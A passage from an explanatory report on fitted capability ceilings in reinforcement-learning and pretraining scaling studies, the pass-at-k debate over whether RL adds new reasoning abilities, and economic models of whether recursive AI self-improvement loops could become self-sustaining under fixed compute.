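This division was much less clear when the researchers started from the complete recipe, reversed one choice at a time, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every variant had nearly the same ceiling, within the margin of 0.02. Going back to DAPO, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed A. Several of the choices probably prevent the same instabilities, so the recipe can lose any one of those choices and keep nearly the same ceiling. A change that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe may therefore only improve the efficiency of a good one.

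### What a target score costs

Solving the sigmoid for compute gives the cost of reaching a score R:

C = C_mid × ((R − R_0) / (A − R))^(1/B).

As with the floor under the loss, the cost grows without limit as R approaches A.

In one early test, Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer, which produces the probability of each next token, from the usual 16 bits to the slower 32, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. By these fits, enough compute can bring the model to a score of 0.55 only if the final layer uses 32 bits.

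Suppose both recipes start from a score of 0.25 and share the standard ScaleRL values of B and C_mid. Only the ceilings below come from the precision test.

| Target score | GPU-hours with a ceiling of 0.52 | GPU-hours with a ceiling of 0.61 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4,400 | 2,900 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 9,500 | 3,900 | 2.4 |
| 0.519 | 47,000 | 4,500 | 10 |
| 0.55 | Unreachable | 5,900 | – |
| 0.60 | Unreachable | 16,000 | – |

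Comparing the recipes only at a score of 0.45 would show a modest efficiency gain. The compute needed to reach a high score is also sensitive to small errors in A. If the higher ceiling were 0.63, reaching a score of 0.60 would take about 9,000 GPU-hours, and if it were 0.59, that score would be unreachable.

Numerical precision affects more than speed here because one program generates the answers and another updates the model. Their kernels round differently, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training rule divides one probability by the other to measure how far the model has changed. If one program calculates 0.020 and the other 0.021, the rule registers a 5% change even though the model is the same. Using a 32-bit final layer in both programs makes these false changes smaller.

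The evidence for a ceiling of exactly 0.52 is limited. The early tests were short, mostly 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some recipes became unstable after that. Removing the 32-bit layer from the complete ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although Scout still did better with the layer. So the precision change raised the early recipe's ceiling but may not have raised the complete recipe's.

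### Fixed data and unlimited compute

In ordinary training, a method's ceiling matters most when text runs out before compute does. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while training compute quadruples. They therefore trained every recipe on the same 200 million tokens of web text and compared the losses they would approach with unlimited compute.

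The standard recipe repeats the text several times and makes the model larger. Its loss falls to 3.75, then rises as the model memorises the text. Extra compute beyond that point makes the model worse, so the lowest loss takes the place of a limit.

Kim and colleagues then retuned the weight decay for each model size. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss kept falling as the models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and it fitted the curve

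L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A single model of unlimited size would therefore approach a loss of 3.43. The curve puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model at about 3.47, so the extrapolation covers only the last 0.04. However, the researchers fitted three numbers to four points, which leaves little room to test the formula.

They next trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling.

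| Recipe | Loss with 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 at best |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 2.4% to 4.2%. When the researchers repeated the single-model runs with three random starting points, the estimated limit varied by at most 0.02, less than any gap in the table. The 3.17 is less certain than the 3.43 because it comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other fitted curves.

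Some of the measured results don't depend on extrapolation. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained with the same recipe. The researchers also had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. It reached 3.36, also below the estimated limit. A single small model can therefore reach this loss, so the 3.43 limit came from how the earlier single models were trained.

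Kim and colleagues express the gains as savings in data. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match the limit for a single model with strong weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match the limit for large ensembles of large models. The best models they trained cut the data needed by factors of 2.09 and 3.75, so most of the estimated benefit was measured rather than extrapolated.

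All of these ceilings assume a fixed amount of text. The researchers repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted curves to show how the limits change with more data. With unlimited text, the recipes' losses would approach values between 1.89 and 1.96, close enough that the true limit may be the same for all of them. If so, better weight decay and ensembling raise the ceiling for a developer who has run out of text, and reduce the amount of text needed to reach a given loss for one who can still get more. The fits suggest that this reduction stays about the same as the amount of text grows, but the largest dataset tested was nearly 900 times smaller than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens.

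### Ceilings that mislead

A sigmoid is hard to distinguish from other curves before it starts to level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, one on maths problems and one on maths and coding problems. They fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps: a sigmoid, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted almost equally well, so the fits could not show whether either model would level off. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the maths model stayed closer to the straight line, while the maths-and-coding model levelled off as the sigmoid had predicted.

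The fitted ceiling can depend on how researchers measure compute. On one coding test, Cheng and colleagues' sigmoid for the maths-and-coding model had a ceiling of 0.485 when they plotted scores against GPU-hours, and 0.380 when they used training steps instead. The model scored 0.367 at step 200, so it was either close to its ceiling or had a lot of improvement left, depending on which fit is used. The fit for the maths model on the same test gives almost no information about the ceiling, because it returned the highest value allowed, 1, with a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours.

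*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that its fitted ceiling moved by only 1.1% when the curve was refitted without part of the data. But every refit used the same formula, so this test can't show whether the formula is wrong. The paper treats the fitted ceiling as a supplement to long runs because nobody can observe the true one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), only the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, had enough data to determine the sigmoid, and the analysis of the larger models uses a straight line instead.

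A ceiling estimated for one model and dataset may not hold for another. Khatri and colleagues' ceiling of 0.645 is for an 8-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same problems. A larger model raised it, and a larger set of problems might too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that a lower loss before reinforcement learning predicts a higher ceiling afterwards. Someone who compares two reinforcement learning recipes on different starting models could therefore mistake a better starting model for a better recipe. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that not every reinforcement learning task has a scaling law.

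A test with a maximum score can make a method seem to have reached its ceiling when it hasn't. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so its curve must level off even if the model keeps getting better at harder problems. Errors in the answer key can lower the limit further. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. A harder test with a checked answer key can show whether the method is still improving.

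A recipe with a lower ceiling can also lead for a long time. If the standard ScaleRL run and the run with answers of up to 32,000 tokens both start from 0.25, the fitted curves put the standard recipe at 0.59 after 10,000 GPU-hours and the long-answer recipe at 0.43. The curves cross at about 37,000 GPU-hours, and by 100,000 the long-answer recipe is ahead by 0.64 to 0.61. A developer who tested both for 10,000 GPU-hours and kept the leader would have chosen the recipe with the lower ceiling.

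### New abilities or easier sampling

The ceiling A measures how often the model succeeds in a single attempt. A higher A doesn't show that reinforcement learning has taught the model anything new, because the base model (the model before this training) might have found the same answers with more attempts. In that case, the training has reduced the number of attempts needed to get a correct answer. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it does more than that.

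The usual test is called pass-at-k. A model makes k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to several families of models in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt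 success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while success with 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain this result, since a maths checker looks only at the final answer. They read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in one maths test. The base model had solved 25 of these, with at least one valid solution for 24, and the trained model had also solved 25, with valid solutions for 23. Guessing therefore explains few of the base model's successes on these problems. By contrast, a distilled model, trained on solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

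Pass-at-k doesn't strictly measure a ceiling, because almost any model would solve every problem given unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. A pass-at-k result is therefore meaningful only for a stated k.

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. According to Khatri and colleagues, it used about 2,000 training steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. On this view, the earlier models hadn't trained for long enough. Khatri and colleagues' own run used about six times as much compute, but they measured single-attempt success, so it doesn't settle whether longer training gives a model abilities its base model lacked.

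*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism, in which reinforcement learning improves small steps the model can already do, and the model combines them into solutions it couldn't produce before. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time without having learned any new step.

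Such a task is hard to learn directly. Many training rules compare a group of answers to the same problem, so if all of them are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. At one success in 27,000 attempts, only about one in 1,700 groups of 16 answers would contain a correct one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training fails to extend a model's range, and claims that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can overcome it. The paper would count the range as extended if the model could solve previously unsolved problems with the same large number of attempts.

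By that standard, the latest evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues gave their base model and its maths-trained version 1,024 attempts at each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after training.

| Test | 1 attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
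| CodeContests (coding) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| BoxNet (reasoning task) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the loss on one and the gain on the other are each only two problems. The gain on BoxNet is much larger. Gemma, a second model family, also improved there, from 16% to 30%, even though its single-attempt score fell. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training tends to extend the range on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds.

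They also prove, in a simplified model of training, that this can happen without any new strategy. Suppose the base model uses the right approach once in 10,000 attempts. It then has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the approach 100 times as common, at least one success is almost certain. A higher score at large k can therefore come from a strategy that the base model already had.

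A direct comparison of strategies doesn't settle the question either. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort solutions to 240 questions by approach. The trained model used fewer approaches per question than the base model (2.66 on average, compared with 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used an approach that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that an approach is new, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples.

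Multiple-choice tests are especially unsuitable for pass-at-k because repeated guessing can produce the right answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, 16 random guesses have a 99% chance of including the correct answer. With 1,024 attempts per question, the base model scored 100% and the trained model scored 97.5%. The trained model probably scored lower because it kept choosing the same wrong answer to a few questions, which isn't evidence that it lost knowledge.

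The experiments support a gain in sampling efficiency much more strongly than a gain in the ceiling. Which model is better can depend on how many attempts a user can run and check. On AIME 2024, the trained model is about twice as likely as the base model to solve a problem in one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 25.

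## How to work out which gain a recursive loop needs

The same improvement can keep one recursive loop going and do nothing for another. For example, training that makes correct answers more frequent without adding new ones helps a loop that is limited by the compute its attempts take, but not one that needs results no attempt has yet produced. You can find out which gain a loop needs by tracing what each round contributes to research, then checking how far that gain is from its limit.

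A loop can also run for years without self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. Whether acceleration becomes self-sustaining depends on how strong the feedback is.

### What each round gives back

Most ideas for improving an AI system need testing, and tests take chip time. If an AI system finds a way to run each test in half the time, researchers can run twice as many in a month and find the next improvement sooner. Throughput gains do this by raising utilisation, which can't pass 100%. Compute-efficiency gains do it by cutting the operations in each test, if they work at that test's size. A method that saves compute only in the largest runs doesn't speed up small tests. A higher capability ceiling doesn't speed up tests, though it may give researchers better ones to run.

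Better software can also let each chip run more AI workers. Eth and Davidson illustrate this loop with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. The tipping point is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

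The researchers in the toy model never get better at the job, so efficiency gains alone are enough for a recursive loop, as long as copies of the existing system can find the next improvement. The relevant efficiency is that of running a finished model, which improves more slowly than training efficiency. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) argues from the Chinchilla results that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes running a model only two to four times as efficient.

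In another loop, each generation of models is better at research than the last. Compute-efficiency gains help this loop when a developer uses the saving to build a more capable model, and throughput gains help in the same way, but less. Both stop helping when the method nears its ceiling. If that ceiling is too low for the remaining research, only a gain that raises it can restart the loop.

In the last loop, better or cheaper models earn revenue, which pays for more chips, which train better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that this can happen without any new algorithm, because extra chips alone improve models. All three gains can add to revenue or cut costs. The paper predicts that the wider economic loops will be slower than those in software, but investors can put money in before the revenue arrives, and they currently finance most of the laboratories'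 spending.

| What returns to research | Throughput gain | Compute-efficiency gain | Ceiling gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster experiments | Helps until utilisation nears its limit | Helps if the saving appears at the size of the experiments | No direct help |
| More AI workers per chip | Helps, with the same limit | Helps if the model becomes cheaper to run | Needed only if no number of copies can find the next improvement |
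| More able models | Helps a little, through larger training runs | Helps until the method nears its ceiling | Needed after that |
| Revenue that buys chips | Lowers the cost of serving users | Lowers costs or improves the product; scale-dependent gains grow as chips are added | Allows products that no budget could provide before |

These entries follow from the definitions of the gains, and nobody has tested them together. In practice, laboratories run all four loops at once, and their feedback effects add together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that cheaper AI workers can start self-sustaining acceleration at a laboratory even if improvements in the models' ability are too weak to do so alone. According to the paper, this is probably not happening yet. In a single run, an AI agent working to speed up the training of a small language model found its first improvements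 cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, defined as the inverse of the compute needed for a given level of ability. Four numbers describe the feedback. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

- c is the rise in the models' ability when A rises by 1%.
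- h is the rise in research effort when the models' ability rises by 1%. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments.
- λ is the rise in the pace of improvement when research effort rises by 1%.
- s is the direct effect of a 1% rise in A on the pace of improvement. Past discoveries can make new ones easier to find or use up the easy ones.

The pace of improvement here means the amount added to A each month. If A rises by 1%, ability rises by c%, research effort by h·c%, and the pace by λ·h·c%. The direct effect adds s%. A's growth rate is the pace divided by A, so growth speeds up only if the pace rises by more than the 1% that A itself has risen:

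s + λ·h·c > 1.

In most industries s is well below 1. Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives the form that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses:

r·h·c > 1, where r = λ / (1 − s).

The returns to research, r, measure how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate r from past data without knowing λ or s.

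The toy model is the special case in which AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so h·c is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. When humans still do much of the work, h is smaller, so r has to be larger.

The condition also shows that a loop needs a ceiling gain when its models approach the ceiling of their method. Further efficiency gains then hardly make the models better researchers, so c falls towards zero, and so does the whole product. Only a ceiling on abilities that help with AI research matters, because a loop can accelerate while its models stay poor at other work.

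Shortages of other inputs reduce h. If AI systems can write experiment code but can't judge which experiments are worth running, better coding adds less and less once code is plentiful.

### Putting numbers into the condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a rough calibration. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A regression across models puts c at about 6.5, so the index rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles. The calibration assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

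The condition then requires h to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The estimate of what happens in practice is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported working about four times as fast with Claude. If all of that speedup came from the 16 points, each point added ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. The product r·h·c is then 0.56, so doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% needed.

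Both halves of this estimate are weak. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, and total research output rises by less than engineers' output does, because research also needs experiments. Correcting for these would put the estimate even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and according to the paper the effect per point has been growing. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the points and the speedup don't quite match.

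The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on how fast software efficiency improves. Epoch AI guesses that the improvement is about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A tenfold rate would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7% per point, below the estimated 9%, while a twofold rate would raise it to 24%. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

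In a piece for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration is more useful for showing what to measure than for showing that the loop is currently too weak.

### When AI improves only one part

The condition treats efficiency as one quantity, but AI may speed up some parts of the work much more than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a model with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so

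1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2.

Suppose A1 and A2 both start at 2. Each part then uses 0.5 units of resources, so the total is 1 and A is 1. If AI makes the second part ten times as efficient, that part uses only 0.05 units. The total falls to 0.55, and A rises to 1.82. Another tenfold improvement raises A only to 1.98. By Amdahl's law, A can't exceed 2 however efficient the second part becomes, because the first part still uses 0.5 units.

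The feedback weakens as the second part improves. At the start, a 1% improvement in that part raises A by 0.5%. After one tenfold improvement, another 1% raises A by 0.09%, and after a second tenfold improvement, by 0.01%. Each round of AI research therefore contributes less to the next, even if AI remains just as good at improving the second part. The paper calls this a growth spurt. The spurt can start again only if AI begins to improve the first part too.

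A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves is close to its own limit. If a kernel runs at 50% utilisation, it can become at most twice as fast on the same chip. So if the chips are fixed, a loop that produces only throughput gains soon stops accelerating, whatever share of the running time the kernel takes up.

AI probably helps most where results are quick to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help more with making models cheaper to run than with designing new architectures. A program can time a new kernel in seconds, but testing an architecture properly takes training runs at several sizes. The first loops to show impressive results may therefore be those with the fewest doublings left before the improvement reaches its limit.

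### Returns to research and remaining room

In Forethought's simulation, returns to research (r) fall as the remaining room for software improvement shrinks. The simulation begins when AI can do all the research at an AI company, with each human researcher replaced by 30 AI systems of equal ability that think 30 times as fast. The chips stay fixed from then on. The starting value of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. With every doubling of software, r then falls by the same amount, which is set so that r reaches zero at the limit.

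Progress accelerates only while r is above 1. If r falls linearly from a starting value r₀ to zero, it reaches 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the remaining room has been used up. If r₀ is 1.2, that fraction is one sixth. The figures below are calculated from this rule, not taken from the simulation.

| Remaining room | Doublings left | Doublings before acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2, as for a kernel at 50% utilisation | 1 | 0.2 |
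| 6 orders of magnitude | 20 | 3.3 |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 37 | 6.1 |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 53 | 8.9 |

With one doubling left, progress does not meaningfully accelerate. With 6 orders of magnitude left, it speeds up for about three doublings, and with 16 orders of magnitude left, it speeds up for about nine. The first row uses a starting r of 1.2, the value for AI software as a whole, because the simulation has no separate value for kernels.

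The number of doublings depends on the unit. The table uses training efficiency, which Forethought assumes has recently doubled every 6 months. The simulation itself measures software by its value in extra AI workers, which it assumes has doubled every 3 months, so the same progress amounts to about twice as many doublings. The one-sixth share is the same in either unit.

The starting value of r matters as much as the remaining room. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for 58% of that room, but it never accelerates if r starts at 1 or below. The straight-line fall in r is also a guess. Forethought says r might stay near its starting value until the last order of magnitude, or drop much sooner because further gains need experiments too large for the available chips.

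If r starts at 1.2, the acceleration is mild and short. In the simulation, each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)), where p measures how well extra researchers can work in parallel and is 0.3 in the median case. The first doubling therefore speeds progress up by only 3.5%. Even with 16 orders of magnitude of room to improve, the pace would peak roughly 40% above its starting value. The initial jump from replacing human researchers is much larger, with a median estimate of a factor of 8. A year of very fast progress could therefore come mostly from that jump, and wouldn't by itself show that the loop was self-sustaining.

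Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the jump. It also estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, will happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress will.

The estimates of remaining room are based on a comparison with people. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Allowing for uncertainty, it estimates the gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. It then adds 4 to 10 more because learning could be more efficient than it is in people, for example through better-chosen data and learning rules that biology can't use. Much of this is guesswork, as Forethought says, and the totals are far larger than any efficiency gain that researchers have measured.

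### How a new paradigm changes the loop

The simulation has a single fixed limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies what happens when the limit moves. His model calculates a reproduction number, similar to the one that shows whether an epidemic will spread:

reproduction number = χ·a / σ.

Here a is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 3%, half of that benefit survives, and further progress becomes 1% harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5, so each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round. If further progress becomes 2% harder, the number is 0.75 and the effect dies away.

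Baseline research productivity, which reflects staff and chips among other things, doesn't appear in the formula. If it doubles, the benefits arrive twice as fast, but the easy discoveries also run out twice as fast, and the two effects cancel. So a throughput gain that only lets researchers run more experiments each month changes the speed of the loop but not whether improvements amplify.

The speed it can add is also limited, because each improvement has to go into a new system before it can help research. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and two development cycles a year, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times in a year, no matter how many experiments the chips can run. A throughput gain that shortens the development cycle raises this limit. Burtsev also allows that extra compute could raise χ or a, which would change the reproduction number.

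Difficulty in the model grows as ability, x, approaches the limit X of the current research paradigm:

σ = β / (X − x).

The constant β determines how sharply progress gets harder. With Burtsev's illustrative values of β = 2, a = 3 and X = 1, and assuming nearly all of the benefit survives, σ is 4 at x = 0.5 and the reproduction number is about 0.75, so improvements fade. If a new architecture then raises the limit X to 1.5, σ falls to 2 and the reproduction number rises to 1.5. The loop starts to amplify again, although the AI systems are no more capable than before. It will fade again as they approach the new limit, so a series of new paradigms could produce repeated bursts of improvement.

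This is the clearest case for why a loop might need ceiling gains, but the model can't put a value on the results those gains make newly reachable. Burtsev measures x by how much the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, so if the old method couldn't do a task at any cost, the improvement is infinite. The model can still show that a higher limit leaves room for more progress. Nobody has measured a or β for real AI research, and Burtsev chose his values to show the range of possible behaviour.

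A recursive loop can speed up progress without ever becoming self-sustaining. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, yet AI reaches the higher of two ability levels after 74 years instead of 96. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether acceleration is self-sustaining.

### Turning efficiency into ability

The argument that compute-efficiency gains are enough depends on converting them into more capable models. Eth and Davidson count this conversion as a large part of r, and so does Forethought. Forethought reaches its estimate of 1.2 through the following steps.

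| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers, in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Spending the saved compute on more able models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Progress getting harder before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

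The step from 1.4 to 2.8 assumes that doubling effective training compute is worth as much as two doublings of the AI workforce. The evidence is thin. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Without this step, and with the others unchanged in proportion, the final value would be 0.6, and the loop would slow down from the start.

In an appendix, Forethought estimates r for efficiency gains alone at 1 to 2, and concludes that acceleration is fairly likely even if models don't become more capable. But that estimate leaves out the last three steps of the main estimate, which reduce it from 4 to 1.2. The same proportional reduction would lower the appendix's estimate to between 0.3 and 0.6. On Forethought's figures, then, efficiency gains sustain acceleration with a fixed stock of chips only while they also produce more capable models,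 and they can do that only until the method nears its ceiling.

Turning efficiency into ability also takes time, because the developer has to train a new model. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can divide each gain between speed and ability. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a two-month run can take a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute. Forethought added this trade-off to its simulation, and the results hardly changed. The chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year stayed at nearly 60%.

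### Gains that need larger training runs

A loop with fixed chips also can't make full use of scale-dependent gains. Epoch AI raises this as a problem for earlier analyses of software-only loops, citing experiments by Gundlach and colleagues in which most of the measured progress came from two changes whose benefit depended on the size of the run. If that pattern is general, some of what looks like steady discovery is the growing benefit of a few old discoveries, and that growth would stop when training compute stopped growing.

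*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the extreme case with the formula ability = min(A, T)·T, where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows as well.

One reply, from the same paper, is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. They would have had little reason to look for methods that only help small runs, or for methods too large to test. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers could look for better ways to use small runs, as university groups already do. This is plausible, but it's an argument about incentives, and no experiment shows that enough such methods exist.

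Forethought's table of steps includes a rough estimate of how much holding scale fixed would slow software progress. In image recognition, efficiency doubled every 9 months when measured across models of all sizes, but every 16 months at a fixed level of performance. Multiplying r by 9/16 lowers it from 3 to 1.7, which suggests a slowdown of roughly 40%. But the data come from years when hardware was growing, so the estimate may understate the effect of a real hardware freeze.

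Epoch AI doesn't reach a conclusion about the net effect. It notes that models improved in the year before its early-2026 analysis without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains can't easily explain that improvement, and better data is a likelier cause.

### Whether experiments run short of compute

Extra AI researchers might also have nothing to do if there aren't enough chips to test their ideas. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage of experiments caps the pace of progress, however many researchers are added.

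In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive that, with fixed chips and an elasticity below 1, a loop can make explosive progress only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so how much compute the firms added per employee shows how willing they were to replace researchers with compute. The estimate was 2.58, which means researchers and compute substitute for each other easily.

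Their alternative version assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models to stay useful. It divides research compute by the compute of the firm's training runs, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments the firm can run. The estimate then fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

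If the second version is right, neither throughput nor compute-efficiency gains remove the shortage. They improve experiments and the largest training runs equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The loop would need a growing supply of chips, or AI that gets steadily better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

The data don't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the version where that number matters most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on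 final training runs. The two figures may use different definitions of experiments, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the basic data are.

The main reply, from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment at a given level of ability. Researchers may also not need near-frontier experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Forethought adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed down.

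The historical argument counts against the idea that near-frontier experiments are indispensable, but it is weaker than it looks. Part of the measured progress came from the larger runs, so the pace of new discoveries could have fallen without the slowdown showing up in the totals.

Forethought also calculates how fast progress could become with unlimited AI researchers and fixed compute. In the standard formula, with researchers and compute weighted equally, the maximum speedup is 2^(1/b), where b measures how strongly a shortage of one input holds back the other. An estimate from American manufacturing puts b at about 0.4, which limits the speedup to about 6 times. Forethought finds any limit below 10 implausible, since unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software. It guesses that b is between 0 and 0.2, which gives a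 limit of at least 32, or no limit if b is 0.

This range is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers. The economic estimates it replaces come from factories where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two. Neither is a good guide to a laboratory whose AI workforce grows a thousandfold. By the formula Forethought uses, a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds progress up 32 times if b is 0 but only 10 times if b is 0.2. Forethought nevertheless calls the difference between these values of b small in the early stages, while the AI workforce is 10 to 1,000 times the human one. With a hundred-thousandfold increase, the speedups are 316 and 20 times. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year.

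## How to judge the AI research loops that already run

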